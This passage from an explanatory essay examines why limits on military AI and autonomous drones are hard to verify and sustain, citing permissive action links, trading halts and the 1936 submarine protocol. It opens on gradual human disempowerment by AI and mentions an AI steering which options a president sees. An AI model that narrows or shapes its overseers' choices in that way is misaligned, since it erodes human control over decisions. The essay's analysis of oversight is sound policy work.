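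The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms but cannot say how fast these would work, and they call for ways to measure human influence. Earlier waves of automation replaced people in many jobs without making them powerless, partly because employers and states still needed them for other things. Much of the disagreement is about whether employers and states will continue to need people as AI improves.

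### Why limits on software are hard to verify

A satellite that can photograph a missile silo cannot show whether a drone is set to wait for approval. Two drones may differ only in that setting, and a crew can restore it before an inspector arrives. Letting inspectors read the code could show an enemy how to jam or deceive the drone. Even with the complete software, inspectors may be unable to predict how a learned system will behave.

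In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth consider several ways around this, including intrusive inspections and limits on physical features or behaviour that outsiders can observe.

Inspections could compare a digital fingerprint of each drone's software with that of an approved version. If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 had forbidden software, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the owner could change the software on all 1,000 the next day, so sampling is much more useful for checking hardware, which takes months to replace, than for checking software.

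A demonstration can show that a safeguard exists. An army could cut a drone's radio link in front of foreign officers and let them watch it return to base. This might persuade a rival that the drone is unlikely to attack by accident, but not that the army would leave the safeguard on in a war.

**Incident channels** let a government explain that a drone malfunctioned before its rival retaliates, though they do not verify anything. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and the two navies met regularly to discuss violations. Such channels can also leave both sides worse off, because they lower c. If a is 0.8 and c falls from 1 to 0.5, two sides that were keeping approval now both automate, and each ends up with −1 instead of 0. Channels are clearly useful between rivals that have already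 automated. For rivals that have not, channels are safer if they come with limits.

Physical controls are the easiest to check. If drones and their warheads are stored in separate bunkers, people have to bring them together, which takes time and may be visible from above. A drone without enough fuel to reach an enemy's coast cannot patrol it, whatever its software allows. But no physical control would reveal whether an AI is choosing the options that a president sees.

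Limits are easier to verify within a country than between countries. A regulator can arrive at a utility unannounced, demand its logs and plant errors to test whether its human approvers catch them. A foreign inspector is unlikely to get that kind of access to an army.

### Limits that lasted

In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces had custody of some of them. These locks, called permissive action links, are meant to stop anyone from using a weapon without a code from higher command. The United States has kept them because they benefit it whatever its rivals do. An unauthorised explosion would be a disaster for the United States too, and entering a code adds little delay once an order to fire has arrived.

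US missile submarines went without code locks for decades because an attack might have cut their crews off from anyone who had the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, also claimed that the codes for land-based Minuteman missiles were set to all zeros until the 1970s, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, the military kept the locks on those missiles but removed most of their effect.

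Market-wide trading halts, which US exchanges introduced in 1988, have lasted for a different reason. A voluntary pause would be hard to maintain because a firm might profit by trading while its rivals paused. The exchange removes that advantage by stopping everyone at once, and it can see every order. No institution can stop two armies at once and monitor them in the same way.

A limit on submarine warfare failed under the same kind of pressure. A 1936 protocol, which the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany accepted, required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine usually had to surface to obey, giving up its main advantage. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

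A drone that has to wait for approval while the enemy jams its link is vulnerable, much like a submarine on the surface. A rule that a person must approve every strike at the last moment would therefore be hard to maintain in a long war. Requiring a person to choose the target before the drone loses contact is much less of a handicap in combat, so that rule has a better chance of lasting.
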